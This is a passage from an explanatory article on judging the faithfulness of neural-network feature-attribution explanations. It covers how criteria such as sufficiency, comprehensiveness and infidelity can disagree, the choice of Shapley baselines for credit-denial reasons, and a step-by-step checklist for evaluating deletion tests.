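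Training with random masks doesn't fix the problem in the left-or-right task, however. If the visible part of the picture contains no object, the object must be behind the mask, and a good judge can infer this without information about how the mask was chosen. So the mask's position is legitimate evidence about the label. Explanations can also produce masks that almost never appear in random training.

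A judge trained on labels measures how well the selected features predict the correct answer, even if the original network answers wrongly or for other reasons. Training the judge to predict the original network's outputs, as with the surrogates described earlier, comes closer to explaining that network. But features that let the judge predict those outputs may still not be the ones the network uses.

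### Criteria can disagree even when removal works perfectly

Better removal rules won't make all the scores agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a function of four features, each either present or absent. The table shows the function's output as a probability, which is 100% when all four features are present.

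| Marked features | Output with only these | Output without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5% | 30% | 95 points | 70 points |
| 2 and 3 | 35% | 25% | 65 points | 75 points |
| 3 and 4 | 30% | 5% | 70 points | 95 points |

Marking features 2 and 3 gives the best sufficiency, and marking features 3 and 4 gives the best comprehensiveness. A third criterion, *infidelity*, is the average squared difference between the changes in output predicted from an explanation's scores and the actual changes. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 60, 15, 10 and 5 points. An explanation with those scores has an infidelity of zero, and it ranks features 1 and 2 highest. So the best explanation is different for each criterion, even though the function, the input and the baseline are the same. The function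 isn't erratic either, since restoring a feature never lowers the output.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because the criteria test different claims, not because they mismeasure one fixed quantity. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of marked features can be read as more than one claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on these features or that these features are enough to produce it. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and show that they differ in which altered inputs they use, what response counts as support for the explanation, and how they combine the results. The choice of criterion therefore has to be justified by how people will use the explanation. Their example shows that criteria can disagree, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real networks.

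One application is to credit decisions in the United States, where a lender that refuses an application must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Baseline Shapley, with an approved applicant as the reference. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the lender's notice should tell applicants where they fell short of it. An example in the regulator's official guidance supports this by comparing an applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark.

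Choosing an attribution method is harder. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to short history and heavy credit use, so a notice listing the two highest-scoring factors names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason to look for it.

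Ranking factors by leave-one-out would fix this case, but it would miss a penalty that either of two bad factors can trigger alone, just as it missed duplicate inputs in the first section. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, and deletion tests can't settle it, because choosing a test already requires an answer.

### How to judge a deletion test

Someone who has to decide whether such a test supports an explanation can work through these steps:

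1. *Write the claim as a sentence.* If the claim is that the prediction depends on the marked features, use comprehensiveness or deletion. If it is that they are enough for the prediction, use sufficiency or insertion.
2. *Compare the removal rules.* List the fills that the explanation method used, including any used to train it, and run the test with at least one fill that is not on the list. Choose fills that suit the question, because a change of baseline can change the right answer.
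3. *Run controls.* Include a random ranking and an explanation borrowed from another image, which keeps a realistic mask shape but marks the wrong places. If the real explanation can't beat both under some fill, the result for that fill is inconclusive.
4. *Inspect the masked inputs.* Run the network on an input with everything removed. A confident prediction there means that the fill supports some class by itself. Then check the partly masked inputs for missingness bias.
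5. *Look at the whole curve.* In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, the output fell fastest at first under Integrated Gradients' ranking and then levelled off, a pattern the review links to adversarial examples. A single area would hide this. Compare explanations on the same images, and report an interval for the difference.
6. *If the test retrains, look for a leak.* Train a small classifier on the masks alone, with every pixel value erased. If it predicts the class better than chance, the masks reveal information that could keep accuracy high after the important pixels have gone. State as well that the accuracy belongs to a new network.
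7. *Repeat the ranking of explanations under every fill that passed the controls.* If the order holds, there is good reason to prefer the winner for the claim in step 1. If it changes, report each result with its fill, because an average over fills would describe a comparison that nobody asked about.
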